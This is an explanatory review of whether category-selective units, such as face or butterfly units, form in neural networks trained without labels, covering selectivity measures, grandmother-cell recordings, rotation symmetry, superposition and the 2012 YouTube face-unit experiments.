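# Category-selective units in unsupervised feature learning: the evidence, the measures and the checks

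## What is a category-selective unit, and why ask whether one can form without labels?

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many elements called units. For every input, a unit produces one number, its activation. A category-selective unit has a high activation for a single kind of thing, such as faces, kitchens or butterflies, and a low activation for most others. Researchers have reported such units in networks trained on labelled pictures and in networks trained without labels. The reports from unlabelled training are more puzzling, because nothing in that training identifies faces or kitchens as a class.

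AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gives a concrete case. One of its later layers, fc6, has 4,096 units, so a photograph of a Monarch butterfly comes out of that layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. The number from unit 1199 tends to be large when the photograph shows a Monarch. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded this unit's activation for about 720,000 photographs. It went as high as 95, and for most of the photographs it was 0. (In AlexNet's earlier, convolutional layers the same small filter runs over every part of the picture and gives a number at each position. Researchers usually count the whole filter as one unit and keep, say, its largest value.)

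Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to one category and not to others. Invariance is the degree to which its response stays the same when the object moves, turns or changes size. A useful butterfly unit needs both. A unit that responds to one photograph of a butterfly, but stops when the picture shifts a little, is very selective and hardly invariant. A unit that responds to anything orange keeps responding as an orange butterfly turns, but it also responds to traffic cones.

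A layer can also represent a category that none of its units represents alone. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), illustrate this with an old model of reading, which has a layer of units for letters at each position and above it a layer with one unit per word. The word TIME switches on four letter units that together identify it, although each of them also switches on for many other words. The letter layer is localist for letters, because each letter has its own unit, but distributed for words, because each word corresponds to a pattern over several units. So even if a classifier that reads a whole layer can identify butterflies almost perfectly, the layer may not contain a butterfly unit.

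### Training without labels

In supervised training, people label each picture, the network predicts the label, and the training procedure adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. AlexNet learned this way from over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its designers gave the output layer one unit for each category, so it would not be very surprising if some of that organisation by category also appeared a layer or two earlier.

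Unsupervised learning uses no labels. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them, and it is trained only to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning that makes a task out of the data. In one common task, the network has to give similar outputs to two crops of the same photograph without giving the same output to every image. Training uses the fact that the two crops come from the same photograph, but no information about what the photograph shows.

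After training, researchers use labels to find out what a unit responds to. They run a probe set, a collection of labelled examples, through the network and compare the activations across categories. The training is still unsupervised, because the connections no longer change and the activations don't depend on the labels. The labels do affect which unit the researchers single out and what they call it, which is a good reason to be careful about the search.

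If category-selective units form without labels, the data or the task must contain some information about the categories that training can turn into a single unit's response. That would be useful to know about learning in general, and it would also help people inspect networks, because units that correspond to nameable things are much easier to interpret than patterns spread over thousands of units.

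### Hits and false alarms

"Responds mostly to butterflies" can mean several things, which can be distinguished using the table of counts below. The counts are for AlexNet's unit 1199, with the threshold set just below its 60 highest activations. Because AlexNet was trained with labels, they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about training without labels.

| | Monarch butterfly | Anything else |
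|---|---|---|
| Activation above the threshold | 59 hits | 1 false alarm |
| Activation below the threshold | 1,182 misses | about 720,300 correct rejections |

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of Monarchs above the threshold, here 59 of 1,241, or about 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures above the threshold, here about one in 720,000. Precision is the share of pictures above the threshold that are Monarchs, here 59 of 60, or 98%. The base rate is the share of pictures in the collection that are Monarchs, about one in 580.

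This unit would look like a butterfly detector to somebody who saw only its top 60 pictures, and it meets a criterion from earlier work on AlexNet, precision above 75%. But at that threshold it misses 95% of the butterflies, and its activation is exactly 0 for 72 of the Monarch photographs.

With a lower threshold, more Monarchs cross it, but so do more of the other pictures, which vastly outnumber them in this collection. Suppose a unit had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On this collection, about 1,117 Monarchs and 72,000 other pictures would cross the threshold, giving a precision of about 1.5%. On a probe set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other things, the same unit would have a precision of 90%. Gale and colleagues tested the real unit at the threshold that best separates Monarchs from the rest, and found that nearly all the pictures above it showed something else.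 They report this as a false-alarm rate above 99%, but the figure is one minus the precision, not the share of non-Monarchs that cross the threshold.

The strictest standard requires a unit to be localist, meaning that its activation for every member of one category is higher than its activation for anything else. A threshold on that activation can then identify the category with no misses and no false alarms. Gale and colleagues examined 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet and found no localist units.

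### The grandmother-cell dispute

The argument about single units is older in neuroscience. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed that at the upper levels of the brain's sensory systems, only a small share of neurons are active at any moment, and each active one carries a lot of information. Others had already imagined a more extreme case, the "grandmother cell", which responds only to a specific and meaningful sight such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the phrase to a parable that Jerry Lettvin told in 1967, and notes that Jerzy Konorski had worked out a similar idea, which he called gnostic units, a few years before.

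Evidence that seemed to fit came from eight patients with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed the patients about 94 images of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. If an image set off a response, a later session included three to eight different views of the same person or thing. Of the 87 pictures in one session, one cell responded only to the seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing, in costume as Catwoman, and to her written name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so this is a much stronger invariance than responding to the same object after it has shifted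 or turned.

The team recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and the rest from small groups of cells that they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. To identify these 51, the team lowered the response threshold step by step, plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and required the result to beat those from 99 random groupings of the pictures. This is a sound test of whether a response is more than luck, but it provides little evidence of how common such cells are, because the later sessions were built around images that had already produced a response.

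Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that the brain has a separate cell for each person it recognises. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different people or things, and half an hour of pictures can show only a small fraction of what a patient can recognise. The team was also suspicious of how quickly they had found a picture that worked, since this would be very unlikely if each cell responded to only one person or thing.

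In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated what fraction of all stimuli a typical cell responds to. They began by treating every fraction as equally likely, updated on the responses in 34 recording sessions, and got a mean estimate of 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 different things, such a cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

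An experiment could easily miss this. Suppose a cell responds to 0.54% of things, and a session presents 88 unrelated pictures. The cell has about a 62% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. So among cells that respond at all, nearly four in five will respond to only one picture and appear selective for a single thing.

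The estimate assumes that all cells are equally sparse, and at 0.54% it predicts about 16 responsive signals in a typical session, but the recordings had about 8. Waydo and colleagues call it an upper bound, because electrodes tend to miss cells that never fire and the patients were looking at unusually familiar faces. They also allow that the cells may encode how familiar or recent something is rather than what it is. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

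Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who has long defended grandmother cells, disputes the conclusion drawn from this number. In *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (2017), he points to a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. The unit for DOG responds most strongly to DOG but also responds above its resting level to LOG, FOG and JOG, and each unit responds to about 50 words. An experimenter who only counted responses would wrongly conclude that the model was not localist. This seems a fair point about counting, but it does not show that the recorded cells respond much more strongly to one thing than to the other 50. Plaut and McClelland also argue that no experiment could show definitively that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. Most of the field agrees with them, as Bowers, Martin and Gale acknowledge in *Researchers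 Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019).

Newer recordings have added cells but have not settled the dispute. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 signals in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of those also responded to the matching written name. They note that any of the signals that did not respond might have been selective for something the patients were not shown.

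Researchers also disagree about what connects the things a single cell responds to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, think the link is personal experience: the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, though not to the rest of the cast. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed patients 500 photographs from 50 categories. They favour the view that a cell responds to one region in a space of features, and therefore to things that resemble each other in look and meaning. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are unpersuaded by an earlier study of faces that Cao led, which showed each picture only once and used a lenient standard for what counted as a response. If the feature account is right, a cell could look category-selective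 simply because the members of a category lie close together in that space.

Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles. Nobody can show a patient 720,000 pictures or record from every cell in the hippocampus, but researchers routinely show a network that many pictures and record from every unit. Pictures outside the probe set remain untested, though the sample is thousands of times larger. Researchers can also choose whether the network ever learns from a label.

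### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that at least one unit in the network separates a category from other things better than chance, and the Monarch unit does that easily.

Calling a unit a good detector is a much stronger claim than calling it category-selective. A good detector must have a threshold at which both its hit rate and its precision are high, at a base rate similar to the one expected in use. Gale and colleagues suggest a reasonable minimum of more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, and conclude that "butterfly detector" is the wrong name for the Monarch unit.

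The claim that most units are selective is about the whole layer, so one highly selective unit does not support it. The claim could also be true of a layer with no reliable detector, since thousands of units could each respond only slightly more to some category than to others. In the 2005 recordings, the Aniston cell was a perfect detector on the pictures tested, but 861 of the 993 signals responded to no picture at all. The best-known result from training without labels is the face unit that a team at Google reported in 2012. It was the best unit the researchers could find, and the result doesn't show how selective the others were.

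## Why would training without labels give one category its own unit?

Training without labels will produce a face unit only if having one reduces the error that training minimises, or if something in the network's design favours it. The standard arguments for expecting one come from clustering and sparse coding. The main argument against them is that, under many training objectives, a network does equally well whether each of its units responds to a single thing or to a mixture.

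### Clustering and sparse coding

A clustering method summarises many examples by a few centres. The best-known method, K-means, places $k$ centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - c_j\rVert^2$$

Suppose K-means learns a set of centres, and each unit's activation measures how close an input is to one of them. If the faces in the data lie close together and far from everything else, placing a centre among them greatly reduces the error, and that centre's unit is a face unit. Coates and colleagues used K-means in one of the 2012 experiments on YouTube images.

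The argument depends on how distance between images is measured. Two photographs of the same face can differ in almost every pixel if the face has moved or the light has changed, so faces don't form a cluster in raw pixels. Earlier layers would have to remove those differences before faces could form one.

Whether a category gets its own unit also depends on how common it is. Suppose k-means has two centres to place among 1,000 examples spread evenly from 0 to 12 on a line and ten more examples at 29. With one centre for each group, the total squared error is 12,000. With both centres in the large group, at 3 and 9, the total is 7,000, of which 3,000 comes from the large group and 4,000 from the ten distant examples. K-means therefore splits the common group and gives the rare one no centre of its own, although the two groups are plainly separate.

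Some evidence suggests that compact categories get more selective units, though it comes from networks trained with labels. In the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) measured how much more the members of a class resembled each other than they resembled members of other classes. Across data sets, this difference correlated at 0.94 with the average selectivity of the units. Selectivity fell when Martin shuffled images of handwritten digits between classes so that each class contained a mix of digits.

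Sparse coding rebuilds each input as a weighted sum of learned patterns and adds a charge for the weights:

$$\min_{D,a}\ \sum_i \Big( \lVert x_i - D a_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_{ij}| \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, the columns of $D$ are the patterns (each of length at most 1), and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for that input. The first term is the error in the rebuilt input. The second is the total activation multiplied by a penalty weight, $\lambda$.

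If a pattern of length 1 recurs in the data and one unit matches it exactly, rebuilding the pattern takes an activation of 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. If the units match only 16 equal, non-overlapping pieces of it, each piece needs an activation of 1/4, and the total penalty is $4\lambda$. Giving the whole pattern its own unit therefore reduces the penalty by $3\lambda$ each time the pattern appears. Because the number of units is limited, the patterns that get their own tend to be common, strong and otherwise heavily penalized. This favors a unit for a category such as faces only to the extent that its members share a pattern, which is more plausible a few layers into a network than in raw pixels.

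### The rotation problem

A simple example is a layer with two units, A for faces and B for wheels. One picture in ten contains a face and, independently, one in ten contains a wheel. Each unit's activation is 1 if its object is present and 0 if not. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes A's activation to (face + wheel)/√2 and B's to (wheel − face)/√2.

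| Picture contains | Share of pictures | A, B before | A, B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Face only | 9% | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Wheel only | 9% | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1% | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

Both units now respond to both objects. A's activation rises for either, while B's rises for a wheel and falls for a face. With a threshold of 0.5, A still has a hit rate of 100% for faces, but its precision has dropped from 100% to 53%. (Somebody who looked only at B's highest activations would see nothing but wheels without faces, and might well call it a wheel unit.)

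Yet the layer holds the same information as before. The rotation doesn't change the distance between any two pictures. For example, a picture with only a face and a picture with only a wheel are 1.41 apart before and after it. A linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, can still recover the face exactly by subtracting B from A and dividing by √2. So a later layer can do equally well with either version.

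This matters because contrastive learning, a popular version of the crop-matching task, uses losses that a rotation leaves unchanged. With $x$ and $x^+$ for the matching crops and $x_i^-$ for crops of other pictures, training minimises the average of

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)}+\sum_i e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of output activations for $x$. The activations enter this loss only through inner products between pairs of lists. If $R$ is a rotation, then $R^\top R$ is the identity, so $(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(y)) = f(x)^\top f(y)$ and the loss stays the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, state this as a theorem about any unconstrained loss that depends only on such similarities or on Euclidean distances. If one set of units is optimal, every rotation of it is optimal too.

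Labels do not necessarily remove this symmetry. *CCAR* (2026) points out that supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to choose the matching pairs, still has it. An ordinary classifier's output layer avoids it because training assigns a particular unit to each class.

The theorem applies only to the layer whose activations enter the loss, and earlier layers may have nonlinearities that a rotation would disturb. It also can't be used to predict which of the equally good solutions a training run will reach.

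### What is proved about recovering the causes

Mathematicians have studied the more general question of whether a learner can recover the separate causes of some data from the data alone. Independent component analysis assumes that the causes are statistically independent and that each measurement is a mixture of them. Comon showed in 1994 that if the mixture is linear and the causes are not Gaussian, a learner can recover them except for their order and scale.

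Independent sparse features meet this condition, since a feature that is usually zero is far from Gaussian. In the example above, the rotated units are uncorrelated but not independent, because B is 0 whenever A is 0, so a method that looked for independent units would reject the rotation. If the features were Gaussian with equal variance, the rotated units would be independent too, and the method would have no basis for choosing between the original units and the rotated ones.

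Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, in general, independence is not enough to identify the causes of a nonlinear mixture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and prove a related one about disentanglement, the aim of having each unit follow one cause.

Their theorem assumes two or more independent causes, $z_1, \dots, z_d$, with a joint probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ then preserve the distribution of the causes but make every output depend on every input almost everywhere. One way to build such a function is to stretch each cause until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate all the causes together, and undo the stretching. The causes $z$ and the causes $f(z)$ can produce exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities. If a network's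 units match $z$, they thoroughly mix the causes in $f(z)$, and the pictures can't show which set of causes is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this remains true with infinite data.

The theorem doesn't rule out unsupervised training producing a face unit. It covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Such a method needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The theorem also requires a density, so it doesn't cover features that are exactly zero in most pictures, like the face and the wheel above. Contrastive learning also uses information beyond the separate pictures, namely which crops belong together.

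Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, each with ten code units, using six methods on seven data sets of simple images, such as shapes, toys and cars. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants every unit to follow one cause, but they have less bearing on whether one unit among thousands might respond to faces.

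Other theorems are more encouraging. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that contrastive training can recover the causes up to order, sign and an overall scale. It assumes that

- the causes are uniformly distributed over a convex region,
- pictures are a smooth, invertible function of the causes,
- the second view of a picture becomes less likely with distance from the first, in a form that the loss matches,
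- that distance is not Euclidean, and
- training reaches the minimum of the loss.

Because of the condition on distance, rotating a solution can change its loss. In city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, the point (1, 0) is 1 away from the origin. After a 45-degree rotation it is 1.41 away, so the rotated solution no longer has the same loss. But uniformly distributed causes are quantities like position or angle, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a unit for a category.

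Wang and colleagues come closer to explaining why a category would get its own unit. They keep a contrastive loss but forbid negative activations, which rules out the rotated units in the table because unit B's activation falls to −0.71. They assume that the data come from $m$ hidden classes, that a matching pair consists of two independent draws from the same class, and that the layer has $m$ units. One optimal solution is then a form of clustering, with one unit for each class. The unit for class $c$ has activation $P(c \mid x)/\sqrt{P(c)}$, which is the probability that the picture belongs to the class, divided by the square root of how common the class is. If each class has at least one example that belongs to no other class, this solution is unique up to the order and scale of the units.

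Whether the theorem predicts a face unit depends on what the hidden classes are. In practice a matching pair is two crops of one photograph, not two separately chosen photographs of faces. Wang and colleagues reply that the classes can be narrower than the usual labels, such as one type of car or, at the extreme, a single photograph. That makes the assumption more believable, but the theorem then predicts a unit for each narrow class and needs a layer big enough to hold them all. Something else has to group the narrow classes to produce a single unit for faces in general.

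Keeping activations non-negative has a large effect in practice. Wang and colleagues added a function that sets negative values to zero to the end of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. About 90% of the activations for each picture became zero, compared with almost none before, and the pictures that activated a unit belonged to the same class more often. As a side effect, some units never activated for any picture (86 of 512 in one case).

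### Are a trained network's own axes special?

The function that Wang and colleagues added, called ReLU, is also the usual nonlinearity inside vision networks. It acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from other directions. Suppose the rotated units from the table pass through a ReLU. A face at double strength gives (1.41, −1.41), which becomes (1.41, 0). A face and a wheel together also give (1.41, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

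In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear changes before a nonlinearity can be matched by another linear change after it. With ReLU, the only ones are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, whereas any invertible linear change would work if there were no nonlinearity.

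A sparsity penalty also breaks the symmetry. In the faces-and-wheels example, the average total activation per picture is 0.20 before the rotation and 0.27 after it, so the sparse coding penalty is lower for the original units. This depends on faces and wheels being rare. If each appeared in more than about 59% of the pictures, the rotated units would have the lower penalty.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special. They stress that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether nameable features line up with the units, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

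An early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), concluded that single units were no more useful to inspect than random mixtures of units, which suggested that training doesn't tie categories to single units in particular. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a single unit seemed to share some visible property, such as a straight stroke at the top, and so did the images that scored highest on a random mixture. But the highest-scoring images are a weak test, as unit B in the table shows.

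Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, ran a stronger test. Network Dissection scores a unit by how well the regions where it is most active overlap with regions that people have labelled, across a collection of pictures. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, which has 256 units, and counted how many different concepts had at least one matching unit. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 activations, the count fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops, and complete rotations also reduced the count in two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

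Rotating the layer's activations hardly changed how useful the layer was. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a scene classifier that started at 50.3% accuracy, and it reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. So good accuracy doesn't require interpretable units, and the interpretable units are not just what one would find in any direction.

This is strong evidence against the 2013 conclusion for these networks. It does not show that the units' axes are the best available, because a random rotation is a weak baseline and some carefully chosen set of directions might match more concepts. Training a sparse autoencoder is one way to look for such a set. Also, Zhou and colleagues rotated only networks that had learned from labels.

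Godfrey and colleagues used the same test to check whether the nonlinearity is responsible. They compared three image classifiers: a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with the ReLU removed from the outputs of its blocks, and a ConvNeXt, a newer design with no nonlinearity at that point. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the standard network, made no difference in the modified ResNet, and increased the number in the ConvNeXt. Before rotation, the two networks without the nonlinearity also had far fewer interpretable units than the standard one. This is good evidence that ReLU helps to line features up with units. I expect the same in a network trained without labels, because ReLU works the same way there, but these experiments don't test that.

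### More features than units

Even with special axes, a layer may have too few units for everything worth representing. Elhage and colleagues studied this with small autoencoders trained on artificial data. Each input is a list of $n$ features. A feature is zero with some probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ units, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and rebuilds it as

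$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Without the ReLU, such a network can at best keep the $m$ most important features and drop the others. Adding the ReLU lets it keep more than $m$ if the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

In the simplest case, one unit represents two features, and its activation is face minus wheel. The network reads a positive activation as a face and a negative one as a wheel, which works perfectly unless both are present. If each appears independently in one picture in ten, the shared unit causes errors in 1% of pictures, whereas a unit for faces alone would miss the wheel in 10%. If each appears in one picture in a hundred, the figures are 0.01% and 1%, so sharing reduces errors by a larger factor when the features are rarer. Sharing works especially well for features that seldom occur together, and the toy networks did tend to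 pair such features.

In this first model, the units' axes are not special, because rotating them leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also put a ReLU on the units and trained networks with ten features and five units. When the features were often active, many units represented one feature each. As the features became sparser, more of the units became polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, and some networks had both kinds of unit. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. They warn that the extra ReLU doesn't help this model, that the trained networks bypass it where possible, and that it is unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

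Sparsity can therefore either raise or lower selectivity. A penalty on activation favours giving each rare feature its own unit if there are enough units, but if there are too few, rare features can share units with little added error. Most categories are rare in a varied collection of pictures, so whether they get their own units should depend heavily on how many units there are and how much each category matters to the training objective.

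However, a unit can be polysemantic without overcrowding. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units. The rotated face and wheel units are an example, with two units for two features.

### Several items at once

Psychologists use "superposition" for a different problem that arises when a network must hold several items in mind at once. Martin recounts an example that Frank Rosenblatt gave in 1961. A network has one unit for triangles, one for squares, one for the top of the visual field and one for the bottom. It can represent a triangle at the top, but the same four units are active whether a triangle is above a square or a square is above a triangle. A separate unit for each combination of shape and position would avoid this ambiguity, which is called the "superposition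 catastrophe".

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues argue that this pressure produces localist units. They trained recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time, to read a list of three-letter words and then activate the output units for all of them together. Each network had 200 hidden units. They called a unit localist for a word or letter if a gap of more than 0.5, on a 0-to-1 scale, separated its activations for that item from its activations for everything else.

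The number of localist units rose with the length of the lists. An average of 21 words had their own unit when the networks were trained on lists of seven, with a vocabulary of 30 words and an input code in which letters overlapped. With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and the networks developed units for letters instead. The networks had no letter units when trained on single words, about six when trained on lists of three, and about 28 when trained on lists of five or seven.

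Martin raises two problems with these results. Accuracy was only about 20% on lists of seven words from the large vocabulary, so the networks had not really solved the task that was supposed to require localist units. The team also recorded the units' activations for one word at a time, but a unit that picks out the letter N in the first word of a list might do something else by the fifth.

In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained similar networks to repeat lists of words in order. Selective units appeared only when the lists were drawn from a 300-word vocabulary, where 33 of the 200 units had a gap above 0.1 and together covered 23 of the 30 letters. Networks trained on single words, or on lists from a 30-word vocabulary, had none. Five repetitions gave the same pattern. The network with letter units could also recall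 lists of new words, unlike the one trained on lists from the 30-word vocabulary.

Bowers and colleagues propose that a network with a small vocabulary can resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words. With a large vocabulary there are too many candidates, so the network needs a less ambiguous code. This is plausible, but it implies that holding several items at once is not enough to produce selective units, since the small-vocabulary network recalled familiar lists without them. Each letter in this experiment also had its own input unit and its own output unit, which makes a hidden unit for K less surprising.

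A network can also develop localist units without having to hold several items at once. Bowers describes a network trained on one face image at a time, with several images of each person mapped to the same output. Of its 500 hidden units, 16 were localist for a person. The shared outputs act as labels, so this is closer to ordinary classification than to learning from unlabelled pictures.

The 2014 result has also been hard to reproduce. Martin, working at the same university, trained networks on the same task with different software and a different training procedure, because the original settings failed on the hardest lists. None of the units reached the 0.5 gap. Longer lists did not increase selectivity, and the larger vocabulary reduced it. Martin could not fully explain the disagreement, but found that the 2014 networks started from unusually large random weights, which may have contributed.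 Networks that start that way contain more selective units even before training.

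## What did the 2012 experiments on YouTube images show?

In 2012, two teams trained networks on unlabelled pictures from YouTube, then looked in the networks for units that respond mostly to human faces, and both found some. Other researchers had already produced category-selective units without labels, but mostly from small collections of pictures that people had sorted by subject, which gives a network some of the information that labels would.

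### Earlier work on sorted pictures

In *Unsupervised Category Discovery in Images Using Sparse Neural Coding* (2007), Waydo and Koch tried to model the very selective cells that electrodes had recorded in patients with epilepsy. They used a fixed model of earlier visual areas to convert each photograph into 2,000 numbers, then trained ten units on those numbers with a form of sparse coding. The photographs came from three to five categories, usually with 40 per category for training and another 40 for testing.

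With motorbikes, aeroplanes, faces and cars, the best unit for each category averaged 89.8% accuracy at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. Chance is 50% on this measure, and principal component analysis, a simpler method without the sparsity, reached 71.9%. With blimps, elephants, leopards and ketches (a kind of sailing boat), the average fell to 77.0%, because each unit responded to only part of its category.

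The units that training produced depended on what was common in the pictures. The mixed collections contained many faces but few of any one person, and training on them produced units for faces in general. When Waydo and Koch trained the same model on photographs of five people, it developed units for individual people.

In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues trained a deeper network. It learned its first layer from natural scenes and the next two from up to 100 photographs of a single category. They then measured how well each unit separated that category from two others, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect unit has an area of 1, and a unit whose activation is unrelated to the category has an area close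 to the base rate.

In the network trained on faces, the average area was 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. Because these averages cover a whole layer, nearly all the third-layer units were good at separating faces from cars and motorbikes. The upper layers had learned only from faces, which makes this result less remarkable. Lee and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of four categories, and its higher-layer units were also more specific to one category. Norouzi, Ranjbar and Mori (2009), in *Stacks of Convolutional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Shift-Invariant Feature Learning*, also learned their features from pictures of only one class of object.

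In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) object that the face pictures used in 2009 were aligned, uniform and all from one chosen category, which they consider a degree of supervision. They wanted to know whether a face unit would form if nobody had selected the pictures by subject.

### A sparse autoencoder and ten million frames

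Le and colleagues took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels. It found a face in fewer than 3% of them.

Their network has three stages, each with the same three layers:

- Each unit in the filtering layer computes a weighted sum over a small window, which is 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage.
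- Each unit in the pooling layer covers a 5-by-5 block of neighbouring filter units and takes the square root of the sum of their squared activations.
- The normalisation layer subtracts the local average from each activation and divides by the local strength of the activations, which evens out differences in contrast.

Only the filtering layers learn. Training minimises the following objective, summed over the three stages:

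$$\min_{W_1,W_2}\ \sum_i\Big(\lVert W_2W_1^\top x_i-x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^\top x_i)^2}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input to a stage, $W_1^\top x_i$ gives the filter activations, and $W_2$ reconstructs the input from them. $H_j$ selects the filters in pool $j$, $\epsilon$ is a constant inside the square root, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The objective resembles that of sparse coding, but the penalty applies to pools of filters instead of single filters.

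Suppose two filters have activations of 3 and 4. They add about $5\lambda$ to the penalty if they share a pool, because $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and $7\lambda$ if they are in separate pools. The objective therefore favours putting filters that are often active together in the same pool. Pooling also gives some invariance. If an edge moves slightly and the two activations change from (5, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (0, 5), the pooling unit stays at 5.

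Unlike AlexNet's convolutional layers, this network has separate weights for each position, and it has more than a billion weights in total. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. If neighbouring windows are one pixel apart, the layer sizes in the slides for Le's conference talk, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), imply a top layer of about 125,000 units. Each would receive input, through the layers below, from an area of about 76 by 76 pixels, so a single unit can respond to faces in only one part of the frame.

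### How good was the face unit?

The test set contained 13,026 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of faces, and 23,974 distractors, random pictures from ImageNet. Le and colleagues resized them all to fit the area that a top-layer unit covers. For each unit, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the best accuracy, the share of all pictures classified correctly.

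The best unit reached 81.7%. Always answering "no face" would give 64.8%, because that is the share of distractors. The table shows the best accuracy for each method on faces and on the two other categories that the team tested. (The paper gives slightly different figures for cats and bodies in different places.)

| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
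| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| K-means on small pictures | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Best unit, trained without normalisation layers | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
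| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The linear filters are patches copied from training pictures. A filter's score for a test picture is how similar the two are, and Le and colleagues kept the best of 100,000 filters. On faces, this crude method achieves more than half of the improvement from 64.8% to the trained network's 81.7%. On bodies and cats, it achieves less than a third of the corresponding improvement. But the trained network's lead over copied patches is similar in all three cases: 7.7 percentage points for faces, 8.7 for bodies and 6.8 for cats.

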